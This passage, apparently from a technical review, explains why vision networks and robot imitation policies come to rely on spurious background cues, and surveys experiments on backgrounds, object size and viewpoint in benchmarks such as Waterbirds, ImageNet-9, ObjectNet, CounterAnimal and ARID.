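object weight = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) · (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

With p = 0.95, this gives:

| Training time t | Background weight | Object weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
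| 10 | 1.15 | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 3.83 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 6.08 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.47 | 12.98 | 0.11 |

During training, the background weight rises to ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ 1.47, exactly the weight it would have if the background were the only cue, and stays there. The background's influence declines only because the object weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic in training time. Training a thousand times longer, from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000, only halves the ratio of the background weight to the object weight.

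The model classifies all four kinds of training point correctly throughout, so training accuracy does not reveal its reliance on the background. Errors appear when the object cue is weaker than it was in training. At t = 1,000, the model misclassifies a cow on sand if the object cue is below 0.24.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with an added cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. This control set had neither skew. For the skewed set, they duplicated images from the matching group until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change where the data points lie, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same and only the counts differ. Networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue. CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured lines as the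 cue gave the same result.

The two skews can't fully explain the failures of neural networks, because even the control network for the photographs was not completely robust to changes in the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues prove only that the skews account for the failures of linear classifiers on easy tasks.

### Simple cues and prominent cues

In those linear tasks, the background is no easier to extract from the input than the object, but in photographs it often is. Recognising grass may require little more than detecting green, whereas cows are harder to recognise because they vary in shape, posture and viewpoint.

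In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how much a cue's simplicity matters. They counted a cue as simpler if a decision boundary based on it needed fewer straight pieces. Their simplest cue separated the two classes at a single threshold. In a more complex one, the classes alternated in five bands along a line, so a classifier needed four thresholds. One dataset had one simple cue and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example.

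In one experiment, researchers shuffled the values of a cue between examples after training to break its link with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex cues had no effect. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could use the complex cues.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit, and swapping the cars and trucks did not change their answers. One of these architectures identified the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it was trained on them alone.

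In another dataset, the simple cue could correctly classify only 95% of examples, while each complex cue could correctly classify all of them. The networks still used only the simple cue and were right on about 95% of new examples. The statistical explanation can't account for this, because using a complex cue would have reduced errors even on examples like those in training. Shah and colleagues conjecture that spurious cues in real data tend to be simple, which would explain why networks rely on them so heavily.

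Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use a broader term, availability, for how easily a network can extract a cue from its input. They separate it from predictivity, which is how often the cue indicates the right label. In their synthetic data, the core cue was right 90% of the time. They varied the shortcut cue's predictivity and how strongly it appeared in the input, then measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did.

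Networks relied too much on the more available cue, and if it was available enough, they used it over a more predictive one. This over-reliance grew with the number of layers. Hermann and colleagues also derive that, in a simplified two-layer network, the cue with the larger product a · μ has more influence, where a is the cue's strength in the input and μ increases with its predictivity. Cues that are right 90% and 85% of the time have μ of 1.28 and 1.04, so the less reliable cue has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. However, the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias but little about its size.

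A larger visual cue can be more available to a network. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each was a cue to the label. When the cues were equally reliable, a ResNet-18 network relied more on the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network favoured it even if the square was more reliable. A tabletop or wall usually covers far more of a robot's image than a mug does, so training may favour the background even when the mug is visible.

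Hermann and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. The network was more sensitive to the background than the best classifier would be. It recognised more of the birds on the "wrong" background when the experimenters enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour.

### Why a larger network can do worse

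A network is overparameterised when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Larger networks usually make fewer errors on average, but *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) shows that they can make more errors on examples where the spurious correlation does not hold.

They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people were women. They divided each dataset into four groups by label and spurious attribute, such as blond men, and recorded the highest error among the groups. During training, they weighted the groups so that each contributed equally to the loss. Gender carries no information about hair colour in the weighted data, so under the statistical explanation, using it should not help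 the network.

| Dataset | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The small models could not fit all the training pictures, so they had to use a rule that worked for every group. The large models fitted even the rarest training pictures perfectly but failed on new pictures of the same kind, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, so using a small model is not enough by itself.

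Their explanation is that a large model tends towards the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. One of their synthetic datasets has 3,000 examples, and the spurious cue contradicts the label in 300 of them. The core cue is noisy, and a rule based on it alone would get about 16% of the examples wrong. To fit every example, a model can either use the core cue and memorise about 480 examples, or use the spurious cue and memorise 300. Large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the groups were of equal size, a model using the spurious cue would have had to memorise 1,500 examples, and larger models did better than small ones.

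This fits well with the account of geometric skew. Weighting the exceptions more heavily has the same effect as copying them, which leaves the geometry unchanged. A model that can fit all the data may therefore still learn the same boundary. Discarding most of the majority examples changes the geometry because it removes many of the hard cases among them. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on the less than 5% of the data that remained after discarding did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

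### Where the accounts conflict

In all of these accounts, a low training error doesn't reveal which cue a network uses, and the number of exceptions matters. The accounts differ on the role of the margin. In the geometric account, a linear classifier uses the background because doing so widens its margin. But Shah and colleagues found networks whose margins were much narrower than if they had combined the simple cue with the complex ones. Both results can be true, since the object cue in the geometric account is as simple as the background. Still, Shah and colleagues' result means that the search for a wide margin can't explain every shortcut.

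More recent theory supports this conclusion. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks on data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. They show that the network learns the features of the larger clusters first. When the clusters are at right angles to each other, the final weight of a cluster's feature is

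w = π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ its distance from the origin and σ² the average spread within clusters. Suppose each of two large clusters has 47.5% of the data, each of two small ones has 2.5%, and all the distances are 1. With a spread of 0.1, a large cluster's feature gets about four times the weight of a small one's. With a spread of 0.001, the weights are almost equal. The bias therefore depends on variation within each group as well as on the group sizes.

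These weights come from training with a squared-error loss, which doesn't reward ever larger margins. Lim and colleagues also show that a strong penalty on large outputs, designed to stop a network from maximising its margin, leads to the same decision boundary. So a network can still learn a shortcut after its developers have controlled the margin.

The accounts also appear to disagree about linear models. Hermann and colleagues found them almost unbiased, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues and Lim and colleagues derive shortcuts in them. The results probably differ because the studies varied different things. Hermann and colleagues changed the strength of a cue in data where the classes overlap, so a single linear rule is best, and a linear model can find it by rescaling its weights. Nagarajan and colleagues changed the number of exceptions in data that many linear rules separate perfectly,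 so the training procedure determines which rule the model learns. Lim and colleagues also point out that the theory in Hermann's paper assumes very little spread within each class, which removes the effect of group size.

All the proofs concern linear models or networks with one hidden layer, and most of the data are artificial. Shah and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from datasets they built so that some cues were simpler than others. The evidence from Waterbirds and CelebA is closer to practice, but it doesn't always test the theory independently. Lim and colleagues, for instance, used a trained ResNet-18's predictions to identify the shortcut it had learned, then showed that this shortcut was easier to learn than the true label. This fits their theory, but they had selected the shortcut because the network learned it.

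### Learning from a few demonstrations

None of these experiments trained a robot, so applying their results to imitation learning is an inference. Still, both explanations seem to apply to a policy trained on a few demonstrations.

The statistical explanation applies because the object cue is often noisier than the cues to the recording session. A mug may be small in the image or partly hidden, while the wall and the camera angle look the same in every frame of a session. With few demonstrations, correlations also arise by chance. Suppose an operator records five demonstrations of each of two tasks, and a cable has an even chance of being in view in each demonstration. The cable's presence will separate the tasks perfectly with probability 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. An image can contain thousands of such details, so a few will probably separate the tasks even if the operator has avoided every systematic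 bias.

Weaker correlations can add up too. In one digit experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a second channel in which each pixel matched the label only 55 or 60% of the time. The sum over hundreds of pixels predicted the label almost perfectly. When they completely reversed the correlation, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

The second explanation applies because small datasets contain few or no exceptions. Suppose 19 of 20 demonstrations of a task use one camera and the last uses another. If the last has 300 frames, they add little more variety than a single example would, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, much like the copies in the experiment on statistical skew. A VLA model with billions of parameters can probably memorise them. Developers also tend to fine-tune for a limited time, which gives the object's weight less chance to outgrow the background's.

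Pretraining might reduce the network's reliance on the background by making objects easier to extract. But Hermann and colleagues still found a bias towards the background in networks pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining is unlikely to remove the problem entirely.

The two explanations also imply different changes to the data. A closer or sharper camera makes the object cue less noisy, which should help if the policy uses the background because of noise. It would not help with Xing and colleagues' two-camera recordings, in which the instruction was never noisy. That dataset needed some examples that broke the pairing of bag and camera.

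## What experiments show about context in object recognition

Objects in photograph collections tend to appear in their usual surroundings, and training encourages networks to rely on this correlation in several ways. To measure how much a trained classifier depends on context, experimenters change the surroundings, keep the objects, and count the extra errors. Later work followed the designs of three experiments from 2018 to 2020. The networks they tested are now old, so the designs remain more useful than the percentages they reported.

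### The same animals in new places

Camera traps are cameras that biologists leave in one place to photograph passing animals. The background changes little between pictures, and no photographer chooses how to frame the animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, van Horn and Perona used pictures from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3, a standard image network of the time, on 13,553 pictures from ten locations to recognise 15 kinds of animal. They then tested it on pictures that the same cameras took on other days, and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

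| What the classifier received | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| The box, with a sequence counted as right if any frame was right | 5.5% | 12.1% |

Each location had its own mix of species, so a classifier could learn to guess the animal from the scenery. Cropping the pictures removed most of the scenery and cut the gap in error rate between known and new locations from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at known ones. This suggests that the scenery is only part of the explanation. The cameras also differed in other ways, such as whether they used infrared light or a white flash, and even a tightly cropped picture contains a bit of grass. The experiment therefore measures how much the error rate rises at new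 locations, but it can't show how much of that rise comes from guessing the animal from the scenery.

Beery and colleagues also tried a commercial recognition service, Clarifai, on photos of cows. It labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

### The same object on different backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by automatically cutting objects out of photos and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photos. They used ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photos sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one version, the new background came from a photo of the same class, so a dog might appear on the lawn from another dog photo. In another, it came from a random class.

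The background gap is the difference in accuracy between images given a new background from the same class and images given a random one. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so damage from the editing should mostly cancel out. A ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photos, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. This suggests that wrong backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 6 points and that the editing caused most of the other 14-point drop.

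Xiao and colleagues found that the gap was 6 to 14 points in networks trained on the whole of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points in networks trained on the nine classes alone. They could not explain the difference. They tested whether ImageNet's larger number of images or finer classes caused it, and found no evidence for either. The gap nearly vanished in a network trained on random backgrounds, which supports the view that it comes from correlations in the training data.

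Networks trained on pictures with the object removed named the right class 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds contain usable information. More accurate networks tended to have smaller background gaps, even though they were slightly better at guessing the class from the background alone.

In the same study, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's for 87.5% of the objects, but this is a worst case, found by searching through many backgrounds. The most effective insect background fooled the network for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. Xiao and colleagues also estimated that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly, counting an image if the network was right about the original and wrong about the version with a random background. Some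 of those errors must have come from the cutting and pasting, so 35% is probably too high.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used a graded scale instead of a choice between matching and random backgrounds. They erased the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the hole with an image-generation model, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. They then measured how unlike the original object each inserted object was. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights for each class, uᵢ, and the distance between two classes is

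D(i, j) = 1 − uᵢ · uⱼ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The distances from ten classifiers were put on a common scale and averaged. By this average, a hen is close to other birds.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance for all 35 models in the study, which included older convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the most dissimilar objects than for the most similar ones. The drop remained after Bersch and colleagues accounted for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it. Ordinary image models therefore still depend considerably on backgrounds, although the figures aren't directly comparable with those for ImageNet-9, which has only nine classes.

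The scale's meaning is less clear. When Bersch and colleagues used distances based on a dictionary of word meanings or on CLIP's text descriptions, the curves looked quite different. Classifiers may give two classes similar weights partly because the objects appear in similar places. If so, the scale measures both how unlike the two objects are and how unusual the background is for the object. For some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human environments, the trend also reversed, and accuracy rose with distance.

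The same study found that models scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects against plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than on the original photos. So the object supplies most of the evidence, and context adds to it. Moayeri (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, reached a similar conclusion by adding noise to one part of the image at a time. On average, noise on the object hurt performance more than noise on the background, but the reverse was true for some highly accurate models on particular images.

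Bersch and colleagues also analysed the internal processing of one vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small square patches and gathers information from them into a single summary, which determines the answer. In some of the errors, the summary was wrong even though many patches indicated the right object. A rule that used the patches again raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though only on the same sample of images they had analysed. In most of the extra errors at large distances, however, few patches indicated the object by the last layer. An unusual background therefore seems to weaken the evidence for the object more often than it overrides it.

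### Changing background, rotation and viewpoint together

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues took new photographs instead of editing old ones, to build a test set showing objects on random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Recognition models did 40 to 45% worse on it than on other benchmarks. *ObjectNet* has no training set. The reason, quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019), is that collecting training and test pictures separately may help to avoid correlations that large models can use but people can't detect. The test set still has its own biases, since it consists of indoor objects that are easy to move and neither very large nor very small (*A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, 2020).

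Newer models do much better, but ObjectNet is still hard for them. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) compared ConvNeXt V2-Tiny, a small network trained on ImageNet, with SigLIP2, a large model trained on images and text from the web. They tested each model on whole pictures and on crops around the object, which they located with a separate detector.

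| Model | ImageNet, whole picture | ObjectNet, whole picture | ObjectNet, cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-Tiny | 82.4% | 25.7% | 39.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 82.1% | 60.7% | 59.4% |

The two models are equally accurate on ImageNet but 35 points apart on ObjectNet. (Both models had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which makes the ObjectNet scores lower than they would be with a shorter list.)

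Most of ConvNeXt's gain from cropping may come from making the object larger in the input, rather than from removing a misleading background. Janouskova and colleagues also tried cropping to the centre of the picture, regardless of where the object was, and ConvNeXt scored 37.5%. SigLIP2 did slightly worse on the cropped pictures, so unusual rotations and viewpoints are more likely than backgrounds to cause its errors.

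### Whether web-scale pretraining removes the problem

CLIP learned from an enormous variety of web images, and it can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a written description of each class. CounterAnimal, a benchmark from 2024, uses nature photographs of 45 kinds of animal to test whether that variety keeps CLIP from associating objects with particular backgrounds. For each animal, it has one set of pictures with a common background, on which CLIP does well, and another with a rarer background, on which CLIP does worse.

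*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that the difference in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the background. The benchmark's builders used CLIP's accuracy to divide the pictures into two sets, so anything that made one set harder could have contributed to the difference. For instance, the flamingos have different poses in the two sets.

To find out which part of a picture CLIP had used, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches into clusters, hid one cluster at a time from the network, and recorded how far the match between picture and label fell. If s is the original match and sₖ the match without cluster k, the cluster's share of the influence is

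wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

In one study, researchers classed an error as background-driven if the influential clusters overlapped mainly with the background. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the wrong label was similar to the right one, as "cheetah" is to "jaguar". They called errors with similar labels fine-grained confusions.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the pictures with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with rare ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.3% of those on rare ones, or 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures in each group. They therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference. About 60% of all the errors were fine-grained confusions.

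The method probably underestimates the background's effect. For example, when a model mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah, most of the evidence for "cheetah" may come from the spotted coat, while a grassy plain in the background makes the model choose cheetah over jaguar. The method would count this as a confusion between similar animals, although a different background would have prevented it.

Janouskova and colleagues tested SigLIP2 on CounterAnimal, where it scored 92.0% on the common backgrounds and 82.4% on the rare ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal shrank this difference by only a sixth, from 9.5 to 7.9 points. For ConvNeXt, cropping shrank the difference by about a quarter, from 15.6 to 11.5 points. The crops still contained some background, but most of the difference seems to have causes other than the background.

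Backgrounds can still affect large models. Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled benchmark, COVAR. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 1,650 ImageNet photos on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy on the edited images was 24 points lower on average than on the original photos. Accuracy barely fell for some classes but dropped by more than 50 points for others. Unlike ImageNet-9, this comparison has no same-class control, so part of the loss may come from the editing.

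They then made further versions of these pictures, for example by shrinking the object or changing the viewpoint, and tested 18 models of the CLIP type. They report background-driven errors as a share of each model's errors. Multiplying this share by the error rate gives the percentage of all pictures that a model got wrong because of the background:

| Model, from oldest training data to newest | Error rate, varied backgrounds | Share of errors driven by background | Background-driven errors, % of all pictures | The same, with the object shrunk |
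|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 52.1% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 42.4% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 19.4% |
| ViT-bigG (LAION-2B) | 38.4% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| ViT-H at 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 34.8% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 18.5% |

The larger of these models make fewer errors overall, but the share of errors due to the background hardly changes from the smallest model (ViT-B/32) to the largest (ViT-bigG). Scale and better data have therefore made these background errors less common but have not eliminated them.

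Object size affects the background's share of errors more than model size does. Shrinking the object roughly doubled that share for most models. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much but left the background's share nearly unchanged. For ViT-H, the error rate was 61% with shrunken objects and 63% with new viewpoints, but the background accounted for 30% of the errors with shrunken objects and 17% with new viewpoints.

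Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that models with smaller patches consistently rely less on the background. Their results support this for small objects. But for normal-sized objects, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had a slightly higher share of background-driven errors than ViT-B/32, despite its smaller patches.

### Models that answer questions about images

Large vision-language models answer written questions about a picture, so they have no fixed list of labels to correlate with backgrounds. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations behind these models' mistakes. GPT-4o wrongly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks. It then reviewed these errors and attributed 1,717 to spurious cues, and human annotators agreed in 194 cases. For each of the 194, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and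 ten without. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

In one example, the model answers that a person walking with ski poles is skiing, and in another, that a person near a lake is wet. The background is the misleading cue in only some of the questions. In 37% of the questions, the misleading cue is the most prominent thing in the picture, and in 33% it is an object that usually appears with another.

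The best of 15 models answered 35.0% of the 124 original questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for guessing. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 68% and 85%. The below-chance scores are partly due to Yang and colleagues choosing only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, since other models often make the same mistakes. The generated images are a fairer test. On those with the cue, the strongest models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, scored about 50%, which is 33 to 35 percentage points below their scores on ordinary questions.

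Some of the cues that passed the filter may have no real effect. A model that is right half the time will, in 13% of cases, score at least 30 percentage points lower on ten images with a cue than on ten without it, even if the cue has no effect. With three models, up to a third of such questions could pass the filter by chance. But 124 of the 194 questions (64%) passed, so chance can't explain most of the set.

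SpuriVerse shows that these models can rely on misleading cues, but it does not establish how often they do. Annotators confirmed a spurious cue in only 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share may be higher, because the annotators saw only errors that GPT-4o had first attributed to such a cue. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

Adding a warning about spurious cues to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model. Yang and colleagues trained it on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on questions about others. Its score rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

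These results suggest that models may depend on shortcuts for their ordinary performance. Alternatively, the fine-tuned model may have learned a new shortcut. In every training image, the most obvious cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could do well by avoiding that answer. This would hurt its performance on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the lost performance but lowered the score on the misleading questions to 64.8%.

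### When using context is a fault

People use context too. A badly blurred keyboard looks like a white blob on its own, but most people recognise it in a picture of an office. Janouskova and colleagues object to dismissing all frequent pairings of object and background as spurious. Many species of fungus, for instance, grow only in certain surroundings, so the surroundings are evidence of the species.

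Suppose a classifier has to choose between two labels. In 80% of pictures the object is clear, and its shape indicates the right label 99% of the time. In the other 20% the object is blurred, and its shape indicates the right label only 60% of the time. In training, the background indicates the right label 90% of the time, and errors in shape and background are independent.

| Rule | Background right 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
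|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the object | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Always use the background | 90.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Use the object when it is clear, the background when it is blurred | 97.2% | 89.2% | 81.2% |

The mixed rule works best in surroundings like those in training. A blurred object's shape is right 60% of the time, so the mixed rule remains better than using the object alone as long as the background is right more often than that. For a clear object, the background would have to be right more than 99% of the time to be more reliable than the shape.

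Using the background is a fault when the model follows it over an object cue that would be more reliable where the model is used. A model can detect from the image whether the object is clear, but it usually can't detect whether the background is still reliable, because the training data show only how reliable it was in the past. When the correlation reverses, the mixed rule still loses 16 points, compared with 80 for the rule that always uses the background.

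Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, tested whether networks can be good at recognising both clear objects on mismatched backgrounds and blurred, fogged or similarly degraded objects on their usual backgrounds. They trained 170 networks on each of two datasets. Each of ten kinds of object usually appeared against its own background colour in one dataset and in its own type of scene in the other.

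Networks that did better on mismatched backgrounds did worse on degraded objects, with correlations of −0.94 for the colours and −0.88 for the scenes. Training methods meant to make a network ignore the background usually lowered its accuracy on degraded objects. A researcher who tested such a method only on mismatched backgrounds would see only an improvement. The trade-off may be milder in practice, because the background always matched in the test with degraded objects, so relying on it could never cause an error.

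Ying and colleagues propose that a network should represent object and background separately, then give the object a large weight and the background a small one. They measure the separation by changing the object and seeing how much of the resulting change in the network's internal representation falls within the part that encodes the background:

separation = 1 − (change within the background part) / (total change)

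The evidence for the weighting is stronger than the evidence for the separation. For the colour dataset, measures of weighting, together with the training method and in-distribution accuracy, explained 96.1% of the variation in average accuracy across the two tests. Adding measures of separation raised this to only 96.3%, and raised the figure for the scene dataset from 85.7% to 86.8%.

The researchers also altered the networks directly to make the two representations overlap more. Accuracy on mismatched backgrounds fell from 43.2% to 35.3%, but accuracy on degraded objects rose from 82.5% to 87.4%, so the average fell by only 1.5 points. The separation was only 0.016 out of 1 before the change, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a network with high separation could do.

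Janouskova and colleagues separate the object from its background outside the classifier. A detector proposes boxes that might contain an object and gives each a score w for how much its contents look like an object. The classifier labels the crop from each box with a confidence p, and the system picks the crop with the highest product w · p. It uses that crop's label if the product exceeds the classifier's confidence for the whole image times the highest w. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image, so context can decide the label only when no crop scores high enough.

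| Test | Model | Whole picture | Cropped to the object | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SigLIP2 | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | SigLIP2 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ObjectNet | SigLIP2 | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Fungus species | ConvNeXt, fine-tuned | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Dog breeds with changed backgrounds | ConvNeXt, fine-tuned | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

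The combination did better than either input alone in four of these five tests. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes simply from having two predictions to choose between. The detector also sometimes picks the wrong object, so the lower scores on cropped pictures aren't entirely due to the loss of context.

The dog breeds are the exception. They come from Spawrious, a synthetic dataset in which each breed has its own type of background during training and the pairings change in the test. The whole picture misled ConvNeXt so badly that using it at all lowered accuracy by 11 points. SigLIP2, which had no training on these pictures, recognised 95.3% of the dogs from the whole picture. This suggests that the changed backgrounds were not confusing in themselves, and that ConvNeXt most likely learned to rely on backgrounds from the narrow dataset used for fine-tuning.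 However, the two models also differ in size, and ConvNeXt's score varied a lot depending on when training stopped.

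## Recognising objects through a robot's own camera

People who take photographs usually put the object in the middle, light it well and choose an angle that makes it easy to recognise. A robot's camera points wherever the robot is facing, so the same object may be tilted, far away, half hidden or at the edge of the picture. Most vision networks learn first from photographs taken by people, so a robot's pictures differ from that initial training data, a mismatch called distribution shift.

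D'Innocente, Carlucci and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bridging between Computer and Robot Vision through Data Augmentation* that web photos of the same kind of object can have very different backgrounds, whereas a robot often takes many pictures in one room or office. In robot pictures, more of the variation comes from the object's size and position.

### A robot on patrol

For *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild* (2017), Loghmani, Caputo and Vincze sent a wheeled robot around an indoor space, where it stopped at four points to sweep its camera across the scene. The camera recorded both colour and depth (RGB-D). They ran ten sessions of about an hour on different days and at different times, with 30 or 31 objects placed around the space, and moved the objects between rounds. The resulting Autonomous Robot Indoor Dataset (ARID) has more than 6,000 frames and 120,000 boxes drawn around objects.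 It covers 51 categories of food and household items, with three objects in each.

Loghmani and colleagues compared two sets of training images to see which better prepares a network for pictures from a robot's camera. The RGB-D Object Dataset shows single objects on a turntable against a fixed background in constant light. The other set contains 50,547 web images of the same 51 categories. They fine-tuned five networks pretrained on ImageNet on the colour images from each dataset and tested them on ARID.

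| Trained on | Tested on | Average of five networks | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | Web images | 93.8% | 95.6% |
| Turntable images | Turntable images | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| Web images | ARID | 30.3% | 38.8% |
| Turntable images | ARID | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| ARID | ARID | 47.6% | 54.0% |

Four of the five networks did better when trained on web images than on turntable images, even though the turntable images look more like a robot's. Loghmani and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of objects in the web images. Almost every web image can show a different object, while some turntable categories contain only three objects.

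ResNet-50's accuracy was 57 points lower on ARID than on web images, and training on ARID itself recovered only 15 of those points. The mismatch between web and robot images therefore explains only part of the loss. Much of the remaining difficulty probably comes from the robot's pictures themselves. The ARID training set was small, with two objects per category because the third was kept for testing, but the turntable categories are also small, and accuracy there was 87.6%.

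To find out what made the pictures difficult, Loghmani and colleagues tested the web-trained ResNet-50 on three non-overlapping subsets: the half of ARID with the smallest pictures, and two hand-picked sets, one of partly hidden objects and one of objects in clutter. They also trained a second version on web images, adding copies at different scales and with random patches of noise covering part of the object.

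| ARID pictures | Web images | Web images with extra copies |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Partly hidden | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| In clutter | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| All | 38.8% | 44.1% |

Accuracy was higher in clutter than on the whole dataset, but the cluttered set left out small and partly hidden objects, so it should be compared with other large pictures. If the small half scored 23.0% and the whole dataset 38.8%, the larger half must have averaged about 55%, almost the same as the cluttered set. Clutter therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. One reason may be that the networks classified one boxed object at a time and, unlike a robot that grasps things, didn't have to find it among the others.

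Small pictures were the main problem, probably because a distant glue stick covers so few pixels that most of its detail is gone. A network can't recover that detail by relying on a better cue. Lack of practice could also explain the problem, since web photographs rarely show glue sticks so small. The rescaled copies should have provided this practice, but they raised accuracy on small pictures by only one point. This doesn't rule out lack of practice, because shrinking a sharp photograph may not fully imitate a distant object.

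ARID provides no comparable figures for lighting, background or viewpoint. Loghmani and colleagues let all three vary freely, as they would in a real room, so they couldn't isolate the effect of each.

### Objects shown to a humanoid

Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017), in *Are we done with object recognition?*, controlled the viewpoint and background more closely. A person held up 200 objects from 20 categories in front of iCub, a humanoid robot, which tracked each object with its cameras. The person made five recordings of every object:

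- rotating it like a steering wheel, with the same side facing the camera
- turning it to show its other sides
- moving it closer and farther away
- carrying it around the robot, so that the background changed
- moving it freely

Pasquale and colleagues repeated all the recordings on another day. Eleven of the categories also appear in ImageNet, so they could test four networks trained on ImageNet on both ImageNet's pictures and the robot's. Even when the networks only had to choose among these 11 categories, accuracy dropped by about 50 to 60% on the robot's pictures.

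Pasquale and colleagues recovered much of this loss without changing the networks, by training a new classifier on the output of one of the networks' later layers. The classifier learned from nine objects in each category and was tested on the tenth. Accuracy rose to between 70 and 90%. The networks' internal representations must therefore have contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, even though the original final layers gave the wrong labels. Lost detail can't explain those errors, though it may explain the errors on ARID's small pictures.

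Pasquale and colleagues then looked at one network's errors frame by frame for two categories, mugs and soap dispensers. The network tended to fail when the object was far away, and at regular intervals as the person rotated it. In ImageNet, these objects mostly stand upright on tables, and the network failed when they were tilted.

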